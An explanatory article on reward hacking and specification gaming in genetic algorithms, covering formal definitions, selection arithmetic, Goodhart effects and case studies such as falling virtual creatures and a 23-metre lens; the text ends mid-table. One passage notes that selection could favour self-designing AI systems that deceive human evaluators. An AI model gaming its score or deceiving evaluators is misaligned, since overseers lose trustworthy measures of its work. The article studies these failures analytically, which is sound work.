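# Reward Hacking in Genetic Algorithms and Other Evolutionary Search

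## What is a genetic algorithm, and when does one of its solutions count as a failure?

A genetic algorithm solves problems by imitating selective breeding in a computer program. The program keeps a population of possible solutions, scores each one by a written rule, drops the worse ones and replaces them with altered copies of the better ones. After enough rounds, the population usually contains solutions that score far above anything in the first round, though no person worked out how to build them. Researchers have used genetic algorithms and related methods to design lenses and robot gaits, and to repair faulty software.

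These methods are together called evolutionary search, and they share the weakness of being guided only by the score. A designer has a goal (the intended objective) and writes a rule meant to capture it (the fitness function). Sometimes the search returns a candidate that scores very well under the rule but fails at the intended objective. That candidate is a fitness exploit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, call the same failure reward hacking or specification gaming.

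### The loop on a small example

Suppose a hiker wants a computer to pack her rucksack for a long day on a dry ridge. She can carry up to 5 kg. Her water weighs 3 kg, and her stove, bread, cheese, nuts and oil weigh 1 kg each. Each candidate solution is a string of six digits, one per item in that order, with 1 for "pack it" and 0 for "leave it". This string is called the genome, and there are 64 possible ones. Her fitness function scores a bag by its total calories, or zero if it is over the weight limit. The bread has 2,500 calories, the cheese 4,000, the nuts 6,000 and the oil 9,000.

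The algorithm starts from random genomes. Real runs use hundreds or thousands of them, but four will do here.

| Genome | Contents | Weight | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101010 | water, bread, nuts | 5 kg | 8,500 |
| 010101 | stove, cheese, oil | 3 kg | 13,000 |
| 110100 | water, stove, cheese | 5 kg | 4,000 |
| 101011 | water, bread, nuts, oil | 6 kg | 0 |

The next step is selection. In this toy version, the two best genomes, 101010 and 010101, become parents. Most real algorithms instead give fitter genomes a better chance of breeding without guaranteeing it. Crossover then cuts both parents at the same place, here after the fourth digit, and swaps the tails. The children are 101001 (water, bread and oil, 11,500 calories) and 010110 (stove, cheese and nuts, 10,000 calories). Mutation flips the occasional digit at random. If it flips the last digit of the second child, that child becomes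 010111 (stove, cheese, nuts and oil, 4 kg, 19,000 calories). Parents and children together form the next generation, and the loop starts again with scoring.

The two best genomes are now 010111 and 010101, and neither includes water. Crossing them cannot produce a bag with water, and a mutation that adds water to either one pushes the bag over 5 kg and its score to zero. One more lucky mutation adds the bread and brings the run to the highest possible score, 21,500 calories, with all the food and no water. The best bag with water scores only 15,000.

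### Relatives of the genetic algorithm

Other kinds of evolutionary search change some part of this loop. In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs. GenProg repairs buggy software and scores each variant by the number of tests it passes, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from the field.

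Evolution strategies drop the separate individuals. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (Brych and Cully, 2020) describes a version that samples random points around one list of numbers, scores them, and shifts the centre towards the ones that did well. The paper also describes a genetic algorithm that bred neural networks of up to four million parameters by mutation alone, so crossover is optional. A third method, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid with one cell for each type of behaviour the designer wants to distinguish. A new candidate enters its cell if the cell is empty or the candidate outscores the occupant. The result is a collection of varied solutions, each the best found of its type.

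Open-ended digital evolution differs most from the rucksack problem. Lehman and colleagues compare an ordinary fitness function to a horse breeder choosing which animals to mate, and open-ended evolution to natural selection, where there is no explicit target and whatever copies itself more takes over. The most widely used platform is Avida, which, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993. Its organisms are small programs that copy themselves. A researcher can grant extra processor time for chosen tasks, so that organisms that perform them replicate faster. A person may therefore write part of the rule, although selection acts only on the copying rate.

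### A definition

Write F for the fitness function and U for the intended objective, meaning how good a candidate really is by the designer's lights, whether or not she ever wrote that down. The pair F and U can be exploited if there are two candidates, a and b, such that

F(b) > F(a) while U(b) < U(a).

In the rucksack example, a is the bag with water, nuts and oil, and b is the bag with all the food. The rule ranks b above a, but by mid-afternoon the hiker prefers a.

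The definition comes from reinforcement learning, where Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal version in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their candidates are policies, which are rules that set how likely a learner is to take each action in each situation. Their F is a policy's expected total reward under a proxy reward function, and their U is its expected total under the true one. They call the two reward functions "hackable" if F and U rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and then ask how often a proxy is unhackable.

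If every policy is available, almost no proxy reward can guarantee that improving it never lowers the true reward. Expected reward is the sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward for doing so. Two reward functions therefore put different weights on the same counts, and each has its own direction of improvement. Unless the directions coincide, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other, and that change is always available when every randomised policy is allowed. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, which means the designer has already solved her problem, and a proxy that gives every policy the same value, which is useless for training. Skalse and colleagues also show that considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because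 both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

If the list of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always a proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking and never puts two policies in the opposite order. Skalse and colleagues find one by starting with the true reward and gradually changing it towards a reward that would swap two policies. Any two policies must tie before they swap, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that ranks those policies as equal but reverses no pair.

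In their cleaning robot example, a small difference between proxies can decide whether one is safe. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the owner values all three equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but one that counts only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms together. Coarse weights can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, treating them as equal does no harm, but if the last is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the last one alone.

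The impossibility half does not carry over directly to genetic algorithms, because a fitness function need not be a weighted sum, and a genome with a fixed length and alphabet gives a finite set of candidates. Safe fitness functions therefore exist. The hiker could give one point to any bag with water and at least one kind of food, and zero to the rest. As long as she prefers every bag in the first group to every bag in the second, this score never reverses her ranking. But a pass-or-fail score gives selection very little to guide it, which is why designers use graded measures such as calories. A finite set of candidates can also be far too large for a designer to check in pairs. One six-legged robot whose gait has 36 settings with 21 values each has more than 10^47 possible controllers.

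The definition is also strict, as Skalse and colleagues concede, because it counts any reversed pair, including pairs that no search would ever visit. They remark that a learner is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change. A hackable pair of functions is, in their words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". Exploitability is a property of F and U, whereas an exploit is a particular candidate that a search actually returned.

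Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, moved the definition closer to the second claim. They start from a reasonable proxy, meaning one that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their test to say that hacking is possible if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For the hiker, the reference is the bag she would have packed by hand. Among bags packed by hand, more calories probably do go with a better day out, and the correlation breaks only when a search pushes hard for calories. This test seems more useful in practice because it shows whether the search left the designer worse off than before she ran it.

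### Three things that are not exploits

A search can get stuck on a poor solution. If the hiker's run had stopped at stove, cheese and oil, the answer would have scored poorly under her own rule, and anyone reading the scores could have seen that a better one was available. More searching or a better algorithm helps with this problem. An exploit, however, has an excellent score, and more searching tends to make matters worse.

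Overfitting is harder to separate from an exploit because it also satisfies the inequality. An overfitted candidate does what the designer wants on the cases used for scoring but fails on others, so if U covers all the cases, F has ranked it too high. Rescoring a candidate on fresh cases with the same rule distinguishes the two. If it was overfitted, its score drops, and using more data cures the problem. An exploit keeps its high score however many cases are added. For example, GenProg once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the program would have passed on any list.

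Some solutions look wrong but aren't. They have high F and high U, and are only different from what the designer expected. Three well-known cases show how hard it can be to tell these solutions from failures.

**The robot that walked on its elbows.** In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury, so they used MAP-Elites to build a library of gaits in simulation beforehand. They scored each gait by the distance the robot covered in five seconds, and sorted gaits into 15,625 pigeonholes by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, with five levels per foot. After 40 million trials, a typical library held about 13,000 gaits. One pigeonhole was for gaits that kept all six feet off the ground the whole time. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought it was impossible to fill, but the search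 filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, and it plainly is, because the researchers wanted varied gaits, including ones for a robot whose feet no longer work. But that judgment depends on a detail of the scoring. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot was not penalized for anything its feet did before it settled into its gait.

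Brych and Cully later saw upside-down walking again in a similar simulated robot. This time the task was only to go as far as possible, and the robot was trained with a reinforcement-learning method called Proximal Policy Optimization. It quite often flipped over and walked on its back, and the median distance was 1.5 metres, compared with 3 metres for MAP-Elites. Brych and Cully describe the upside-down gait as a kind of local optimum, meaning that the search got stuck. Much the same behaviour was therefore a small success under the earlier aim and a disappointing result under this one, but it wasn't an exploit in either case.

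The physical robot could have produced a failure. A camera on top of its body estimated the distance walked, and when a damaged robot flipped over, the estimate could jump several metres forwards or backwards. A robot lying on its back with a reading of several metres forward has a very high F and a very low U. Cully and colleagues anticipated this and set every reading below zero or above two metres to zero.

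Lehman and colleagues also report an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues, who used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily, but the search found movements that struck the box at just the right angle to force the gripper's fingers apart. The gripper then held the box firmly and could carry it.

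This solution achieves the written aim of moving the box to many places, and does so rather elegantly, but it defeats the experimenters' purpose in disabling the gripper, which was presumably to learn what an arm can do without grasping. Lehman and colleagues treat it as a failure, grouping it with the simulator bugs and writing that it undermined the experimenters' intent. Whether the technique is of any use outside the simulator depends on whether a real gripper would give way to the same blow, or only a badly modelled joint would. We can't tell which from the published anecdote.

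Laura Grabowski and her colleagues used Avida to study how memory evolves. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson et al., 2013), they placed each organism on one of four winding trails of food. Every new cell of trail raised its reward, and every step off the trail lowered it. An organism could sense only the cell it stood on, so they expected it at best to follow the trail and overshoot the end by one cell. In one of 50 populations, an organism evolved that never overshot on the trails that turned right, because it counted its steps.

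In the original paper, the organism turned round on right-turning trails and walked back along the food instead of stopping at the end. On left-turning trails it still overshot by one. It counted 127 steps because a certain instruction happened to be at position 128 in its genome. This fixed number worked for both right-turning trails because they were almost the same length (132 and 133 cells). On a lengthened version of a familiar trail the organism turned back too soon, and on two wholly unfamiliar trails it failed to reproduce. Grabowski and colleagues call the strategy "brittle in unfamiliar environments", but Lehman and colleagues retell it as a flawless solution in which the organism stops exactly at the end of the trail.

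Whether the organism is a valid surprise or an overfitted one depends on the objective. If the objective is to follow trails in general, the organism is overfitted to four of them. Grabowski and colleagues instead present it as evidence that a complex behaviour can evolve without direct selection for it. It is strong evidence of that, and its brittleness does not weaken the case.

In each of these cases the designer decides what counts as a failure, and she may not know her own criteria until she sees the candidate. This carries some risk of emptying the concept, since she could call any unwelcome result a failure afterwards. A fair safeguard is to ask what she would have agreed to before the run. The hiker would have agreed that she needed water, so the bag without water is an exploit even though she never wrote the requirement down. It is much less clear whether the robot team had any view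 on whether walking on elbows was walking. When a designer had no prior view, there is no fact about whether the result is a failure, and she has to decide.

### Where the gap can arise

In practice, the score comes from a system, called the evaluator, rather than from a formula alone. F can diverge from U at several points in that system.

The measure may be the wrong one, as calories were for the hiker. A faulty simulator or faulty hardware may also misreport the right measure. If the hiker's scale rolls over to zero at 10 kg, it reads 1 kg for an 11 kg bag. A test suite turns the objective into a list of checks, and a candidate can pass every check without having the property they were meant to detect. For example, a bag with an empty water bottle passes the check "contains a water bottle". The score may also come from a learned model that predicts what a person or a measurement would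 have found. If the hiker had trained such a model on photographs of well-packed rucksacks, selection would favour whatever the model rates highly, including bags quite unlike any in the photographs, for which nobody has checked the model's ratings.

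## Why does selection find the loophole instead of the intended solution?

A gap between the fitness function and the intended objective causes harm only when a search returns a candidate that exploits it. A person tinkering by hand might never find such a candidate, but evolutionary search often does because it tries an enormous number of candidates, makes more copies of those that score well, tends to reach simple candidates before complicated ones, and returns the highest scorer. This requires no understanding of the loophole. But each of these tendencies depends on assumptions, and where those fail, the search can return the intended solution instead.

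### Rare exploits turn up because there are so many attempts

Suppose each newly scored candidate has the same small chance p of being an exploit. The chance that n candidates in a row are all something else is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of meeting at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Let p be 1 in 100,000. An engineer who tries 50 designs by hand has a 0.05% chance of finding the exploit and will probably conclude that the fitness function is sound. After 100,000 evaluations the chance is 63%, and after a million it is over 99.99%. Runs of this size are common. In *The Gopher Grounds*, a study of simulated traps, Kamath, Zhao and colleagues gave each run of their genetic algorithm 200,000 evaluations, which would make the chance 86%. The gait library for the six-legged robot took 40 million evaluations, enough to find such an exploit about 400 times.

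The formula treats candidates as independent draws, but most are slightly altered copies of the current best. An exploit close to the current population is therefore much more likely to be found than p implies, and a distant one is much less likely. Some exploits can't be found at all because no genome can express them. The formula also applies to the intended solution, which has a small p of its own. Making many attempts raises the chance of finding either kind of solution, so it doesn't explain why exploits so often win.

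### One exploit can take over a population

An exploit matters more if it spreads through the population. Suppose a population has 99 candidates that score 1 each without using a loophole, and one exploit that scores 5. Each of the 99 is worth 1 to the designer, and the exploit is worth nothing. The algorithm uses fitness-proportional selection, so a candidate's expected number of copies in the next generation is proportional to its score. For now, the example ignores mutation and crossover.

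The exploit leaves five times as many copies as an honest candidate. The ratio of exploits to honest candidates therefore starts at 1 to 99 and rises over the next four generations to 5 to 99, 25 to 99, 125 to 99 and 625 to 99. If the exploit's share of the population is x, its share in the next generation is 5x / (1 + 4x), where 1 + 4x is the population's mean fitness.

| Generation | Exploit's share | Mean fitness | Mean intended value |
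|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 20.2% | 1.81 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 55.8% | 3.23 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 86.3% | 4.45 | 0.14 |

A designer who watched only the fitness column would think the run was going very well. This can happen in real runs too. In one search where a language model wrote the variants, a scheduling exploit eventually filled the population.

These figures are averages, and a single exploit can die out by chance. In a population of 100, an exploit that scores 5 has about a 0.7% chance of leaving no copies in the first round. One that scores only 1.01 has a 36% chance, and if it survives, it needs about 460 generations to reach half the population. So under this kind of selection, an exploit with a small advantage may do little damage in a short run.

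Many algorithms instead use tournaments, which pick two candidates at random and copy the better one. The size of the lead then makes no difference, so an exploit that starts in 1% of the population spreads to more than half of it in the seventh generation, on average, whether it scores 5 or 1.01.

### The Price equation

The same arithmetic works for any mixture of candidates. Suppose type i makes up a share x of the population and has fitness F and intended value U. Selection changes its share to x·F / mean(F), so the new mean of U is mean(F·U) / mean(F). Subtracting the old mean gives

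change in mean(U) = [mean(F·U) − mean(F)·mean(U)] / mean(F) = Cov(F, U) / mean(F).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of F and U. It is positive if candidates with above-average fitness tend to have above-average value, and negative if they tend to have below-average value. In the first generation of the takeover it is −0.0396. Dividing by the mean fitness, 1.04, gives −0.038, which is the drop from 0.99 to 0.95 in the table.

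This is the selection part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the full equation is exact because it only rewrites the total change in another form. Critics therefore call it a tautology, and Frank agrees that it is one, in the sense that any mathematical identity is. Here, it shows which quantity the designer should worry about.

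If we replace U with F, the covariance becomes the variance of F, which can't be negative. So without mutation, mean fitness rises whenever the candidates' scores differ. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives this as a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, but there is no such theorem for U.

The effect of selection on mean value depends on the covariance between fitness and value in the current population, which can change sign during a run. Suppose a population has 50 poor candidates (fitness 1, value 1), 49 good ones (fitness 2, value 2) and one exploit (fitness 5, value 0). Fitness equals value for 99 of the 100, and the covariance is positive. Over the first two generations, the good candidates displace the poor ones and the mean value rises from 1.48 to 1.61 and then 1.63. A designer who inspected the population at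 that point would find that both mean fitness and mean value had risen. But the exploit now makes up 9% of the population, and the covariance has turned negative. Over the next three generations, the mean value falls to 1.47, then 1.11, then 0.67.

That is also how a correlation that holds among hand-packed bags can break once a search begins, since selection changes the mixture. The Price equation alone can't predict the break. Frank notes that it doesn't contain enough information to follow several rounds of selection, and *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that this is because the equation tracks only averages, while the next step depends on the whole distribution.

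Splitting the score into real value and error, F = U + E, shows when selection does harm. The covariance becomes

Cov(F, U) = Var(U) + Cov(U, E).

Differences in real value always push the mean value up. Only a sufficiently negative Cov(U, E) can outweigh this effect, which requires the candidates with the most inflated scores to tend to have less real value than the rest. The hiker's weight limit creates this trade-off, because 3 kg of water takes the place of food that would have scored. If inflating the score doesn't reduce real value, selection tends to raise both inflation and real value.

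Harris reaches a similar result for a hypothetical population of AI systems that design their own successors. If genuine capability and deceiving human evaluators both help a system reproduce, selection favours both. He suggests that it may help to base reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, because there would then be no human judges to deceive. Objective criteria can still leave loopholes, though, as the hiker's calorie count did.

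Mutation adds a second term to the equation, the average change between parents and offspring. This change can keep the exploit from taking over if the exploit is fragile. In the takeover example, suppose the intended solutions always pass on their behavior, but only some of the exploit's offspring still work as exploits. If that share is below one fifth, the fivefold advantage can't make up for the losses, and the exploit dies out.

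Biologists call the general pattern "survival of the flattest". A population on a broad, low peak of fitness can outgrow one on a tall, narrow peak, because its mutated offspring still do fairly well. By Harris's formula for bell-shaped peaks, when genomes have ten numbers, a peak only as wide as a typical mutation supports long-run growth at 0.8% of its height, while a peak ten times as wide supports 61%. The narrow peak would therefore have to be about 75 times as high to win. Many engineering algorithms remove this protection against fragile exploits by copying the best candidate unchanged into every new generation, so a fragile exploit needs to appear only once.

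### Exploits are often easier to reach

Lehman and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the intended result. This is plausible, since the intended result usually has to satisfy many unwritten conditions, while the exploit only has to satisfy the written ones. But they are generalising from anecdotes that they picked from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so their evidence can't show how often the simpler solution is a loophole.

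Kamath and colleagues directly measured how easily search could reach different solutions in a toy problem. The candidates were traps for a simulated gopher, each with nine free tiles that could hold bare floor, a piece of wire or an arrow that fires when the gopher trips a sensor at the door. For every trap, they calculated lethality, the chance of killing a gopher that entered, and coherence, the number of properly matched connections per tile in use. Both have a maximum of 1.

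In a sample of a million random traps, 2.27% (about 1 in 44) had a lethality of at least 0.5, but only 0.0037% (about 1 in 27,000) had a coherence of at least 0.5. The genetic algorithm, with a population of 20, usually reached maximum lethality within 200 generations, while runs scored on coherence took about 2,500 to reach their best scores. Lethality is easier to maximise because two wide arrows beside the door are enough, almost regardless of what the other tiles hold. Coherence depends on neighbouring tiles fitting together, so changing one tile can break several connections.

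Neither lethality nor coherence is an exploit in itself, but a designer who wants both and scores only lethality may get incoherent traps. The traps that Kamath and colleagues selected for lethality were about as coherent as random ones. When they used a combined score to reward traps that were good at both, most of the results were still highly lethal and fairly incoherent. Adding the missing property to the fitness function may therefore help less than a designer expects if that property is much harder to reach.

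If an exploit has chance p of appearing at each evaluation and the intended solution has chance q, the exploit appears first with probability p / (p + q). With the gopher figures, that is 99.8%. Appearing first is decisive if the search stops at the first perfect score, or if the two solutions tie and the later one has no advantage. Both conditions are common in automated program repair, where wrong patches that pass the tests can far outnumber correct ones. But if the intended solution scores higher and mutation can still produce it, it later takes over as calculated in the takeover table.

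In *Embodied Evolution*, the best-known illustration of abundance, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight small two-wheeled robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each robot had two light sensors, and its controller received only a signal showing which one was brighter. Four whole numbers between −8 and 7 turned that signal into wheel speeds, which allows 65,536 controllers. A robot gained virtual energy by reaching the lamp. The more energy it had, the more often it broadcast its numbers to nearby robots and ignored theirs, so good controllers spread without a central program.

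In the textbook design for this task, by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, the robot curves toward whichever side the light is on. Many of the runs instead converged on looping. A looping robot always turns the same way and changes the radius of its curve according to the light, so it spirals in toward it.

In Lehman and colleagues' retelling, this happens because spinning controllers fill an extremely large part of the search space, while the textbook design needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part. In the original paper, Watson and colleagues offered this only as one possible explanation. A rough count gives it some support. About 70% of the 65,536 controllers turn a robot the same way regardless of sensor input. About 20% switch direction depending on that input, and half of those switch in the opposite sense to the textbook design. This count doesn't show how many controllers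 in each group reach the lamp.

Watson and colleagues had other explanations, which may matter more. Their controller read the sensors infrequently, so a robot using the textbook solution at full speed overshot before the controller detected that the light had moved to the robot's other side. Looping robots could drive faster. They may also have coped better with walls, with one another and with small differences in hardware. Over six runs, the evolved robots ended up reaching the lamp more often than hand-designed ones (93.5% statistical confidence).

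The looping robots were an unexpected success because they reached the lamp, as the designers wanted. Selection tends to find solutions that are easy to reach, whether they are good or bad. The result is an exploit when the fitness function accepts something easier to reach than what the designer had in mind.

The number of steps matters as well as the number of genomes, especially if some steps lower the score. Lehman and colleagues describe an Avida experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues in which the most complex task was to check whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half the populations evolved the ability. Several of the successful lineages acquired harmful mutations along the way, and in two cases a single mutation cut fitness by half. A difficult intended solution can therefore evolve even when some steps toward it lower fitness, but a designer can't count on it, and an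 exploit that requires no such steps has an advantage.

### The highest score is usually too high

Economist Charles Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lehman and colleagues apply it to fitness functions, comparing them to social statistics that become corrupted when people are pressured to improve them. The law describes this pattern but doesn't explain it. Decision theorists have a more exact result for part of the pattern, called the optimizer's curse. If someone estimates the value of many options with some error and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average exceed the option's true value. This happens even if none of the estimates is biased, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be picked.

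Suppose a designer tests 100 walking controllers for a robot. Their true distances average 10 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A single trial adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 metres, perhaps because the floor is uneven. If the true distances and the errors both follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 scores will be about 15.6 metres on average. Real differences account for only a fifth of the variance in the scores (1 out of 1 + 4), so the winner's true distance averages only about 11.1 metres. Its measured lead over the average controller is therefore about five times its true lead.

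If the designer averages 16 trials for each controller, the error shrinks to 0.5 metres, the top score falls to about 12.8 metres, and the winner's true distance rises to about 12.2. Retesting matters most for algorithms that store old scores. In a MAP-Elites grid, for example, a mediocre controller that once had a lucky trial can hold its cell against better ones indefinitely, unless the designer retests it.

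In this example selection still moves in the right direction, because the errors are moderate and unrelated to quality, so a higher score always indicates a somewhat better controller. Rare but enormous errors change that. Suppose one controller in 10,000 triggers a fault in the measuring equipment that adds 50 metres to its measured distance. A search through 100 controllers will almost certainly miss it and return a controller with a true distance of about 11.1 metres. A search through 10,000 will contain one such controller on average, and if it does, selection will pick that controller. Its true distance averages 10 metres, no better than a controller picked at random, and it will be worse if triggering the fault interferes with walking.

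Averaging a controller's score over more trials removes the effect of luck but not the effect of the fault, because the controller triggers the fault every time. Its descendants can inherit the ability to trigger it.

### Selection for things nobody scored

A candidate's score only partly determines how many descendants it leaves. Its offspring also have to survive mutation and crossover, so selection can favour traits that protect them even though the fitness function does not reward those traits.

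The classic case is bloat in genetic programming. In early experiments, the evolved programs grew larger with each generation, until they took so long to test that the runs became very slow. Researchers could delete most of the extra code without changing a program's behaviour. According to Lehman and colleagues, the useless code spread because a random change usually damages a program but is harmless if it lands in useless code.

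For example, two programs might have the same score and the same 20 working instructions, but one also carries 180 useless ones. If each child gets one random change, and three quarters of changes to working code ruin the program, only 25% of the compact program's children will work, compared with 92.5% of the padded program's. The padded program therefore leaves 3.7 times as many working children, despite their parents' equal scores.

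Padding protects the 20 working instructions when each child receives a set number of changes or cuts, whatever its length. If each instruction instead has its own fixed chance of changing, a longer program gets more changes, and the working instructions are as likely to change as before. Researchers have also proposed other explanations of bloat, so this one may not account for every case.

Bloat wastes computing time even when every program earns its score without exploiting a loophole. It also slows further improvement, because fewer and fewer mutations change code that affects what the program does.

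Mutation rates can evolve in the same short-sighted way. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) first ran Avida populations at 15 fixed rates for about 15,000 generations. The best final fitness came from about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then let each organism's rate change and be inherited. Populations that began above the best rate evolved past it and finished far below it. Those that began below it also finished far below it, by a factor of more than 100. On a logarithmic scale, final fitness was 4.6 for populations that began above the best rate, 1.2 for those that began below it, and 14.5 for those held at it. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution turned mutation off entirely in these experiments, which slightly overstates the result.

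Clune and colleagues then tested why by putting organisms with the best long-term mutation rate in competition with otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The non-mutating type won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so an organism that avoids them has healthier offspring straight away. Mutation helps later, when it produces a rare improvement, but the mutating lineage may be extinct by then.

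If this explanation is right, selection should set a good mutation rate where improvements come quickly. To check, the team built simple artificial landscapes in which they controlled the number of harmful steps between one fitness peak and the next. With few or no harmful steps, the evolved mutation rates were close to the best, and the populations did slightly better than those with a fixed rate. As the number of harmful steps grew, the evolved rates fell to orders of magnitude below the best. The decline also reinforces itself, because a lower rate means a longer wait for the next improvement, which gives an even lower rate time to spread.

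Changing conditions can also favor mutation. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes simulations by Earl and Deem in which proteins evolved towards a moving target. Selection favored larger genetic changes when the target moved faster or further. Lehman and colleagues add that the collapse of mutation rates disappears when selection isn't focused on short-term gains in fitness. An ordinary engineering run has a fixed target and selects for immediate score, and difficult problems often have wide gaps between good solutions. In those conditions, the designer will probably do better to set the mutation rate herself.

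## What happens when the fitness function leaves out something the designer took for granted?

The hiker left water out of her rule because no sensible person would set off without it. Researchers have left out equally obvious things when scoring simulated animals, lenses, molecules, maps of underground rock and learning experiments, and the search has returned candidates that scored well but did not do what the researchers wanted. Most of these cases come from anecdotes that researchers told about their own work, so it matters how the anecdotes were collected.

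### What the collected stories can prove

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to their field's mailing lists and published 32 of the 90 they received. They made everyone behind a chosen story a co-author. Until then, most of these stories had circulated only by word of mouth, because researchers usually fix a bug, rerun the experiment and publish the version that worked.

The other well-known source is a public list of failures from across AI, which Victoria Krakovna announced in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). She merged several older lists and added a form for anyone to submit a case. She wanted behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", though she admits the category is somewhat vague. A story that appears in several such lists may come from a single original account, since compilers copy from one another's lists.

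One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, but neither collection can show how often it happens, because nobody counted the uneventful runs. Lehman and colleagues call a gap between intended and actual selection "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". This is an informed guess about how many of the surprises have this cause, not about how many runs go wrong this way. They suggest a survey of practitioners as future work.

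The collections may overstate or understate the problem, and it isn't clear which. Spectacular failures are overrepresented, which makes the problem look worse than it is. But exploits that nobody noticed are missing, and researchers have little reason to report dull ones.

In a story that circulates online with no traceable source, an anonymous commenter recalls a professor's account of his time at NASA. The professor's team used a genetic algorithm to ration food, water and electricity among three astronauts, and scored each plan by how long at least one of them stayed alive. The scores rose slowly from 300 days to 375, then jumped to about 900. The winning plan starved two of the crew immediately and gave their supplies to the third. Once the team required all three to survive, the result fell to about 350 days.

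The numbers are possible, since supplies that last three people 375 days would last one person up to 1,125 days. But the commenter gives no name, date or publication, so the story is unverified and shouldn't count as evidence. The cases below all come from named researchers, and the original papers, where available, sometimes differ from the popular versions.

### Creatures that fell over

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. He wanted creatures that could travel over land and scored each one by its average ground speed over about ten simulated seconds.

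Lehman and colleagues report that the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some added a somersault to get a bit further.

A rough calculation shows why tall bodies scored so well. When a rigid pole of height h topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves sideways by h/2. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of h/20, so a 2-metre pole scores 0.1 metres per second and a 20-metre pole scores 1. A mutation that lengthens a block therefore raises the score immediately. Walking, however, requires several joints to push in the right order, and most partly evolved walks cover no distance.

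Anyone who watched the animation would have seen the failure. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* still includes a reel of outtakes in which his creatures cheat in unexpected ways.

Sims still allowed tall bodies, but before each test he ran the simulation with friction and muscle forces switched off until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. A tall creature was therefore already lying on the ground when its ten-second test began, and could not exploit a fall. After this change, the search produced creatures that shuffled, hopped and crawled like inchworms.

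He made similar additions for swimming. He gave more weight to speed late in the test than at the start, so that one big initial push would not win, and he measured the greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles would not score well. Each addition spells out something that people take for granted when they say "swim". Peter Krcah had less success when he later bred creatures to jump. They got around two fitness functions in a row.

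None of this required a fault in the simulated physics. A real tower would have fallen over too.

### A lens system 23 metres long

At a 1990 conference, lens designers competed to solve a puzzle called the monochromatic quartet. They had to arrange four ordinary glass lenses to form the sharpest possible image in light of a single colour. The 11 best entries fell into two families, and the organisers concluded that these were probably the best possible solutions, according to Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau (2002), in *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms*.

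The contest scored sharpness by tracing many parallel rays through the system. Ideally they would all meet at one point on the image, but in practice they scatter around it, and the size of the scatter is the blur spot. The score was the average blur for light arriving at three angles (0°, 10.5° and 15°). Beaulieu and colleagues turned this into the fitness function

fitness = 1 / (1 + blur),

and divided the result by the percentage of distortion whenever that exceeded 1%. Nothing in the formula depends on length, weight or cost.

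Lehman and colleagues write that a later evolved design beat both families "by a factor of two", but that one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. The lens team's own paper, *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007), reports a smaller improvement. Its blur spot was 0.00167 mm, against 0.00218 mm for the best contest entry, which is 23% smaller, or a factor of about 1.3. The paper also notes that the system was 23 metres long. All four members of the lens team co-authored Lehman's anecdote collection, so even a first-hand account can contain a wrong number.

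The team's earlier results make the giant lens look stranger still. The first three lengths below are sums of the published thicknesses and gaps.

| Design | Blur compared with the best contest entry | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Best contest entry, 1990 | – | 0.34 m |
| Genetic algorithm, 2002 | 23% smaller | 0.59 m |
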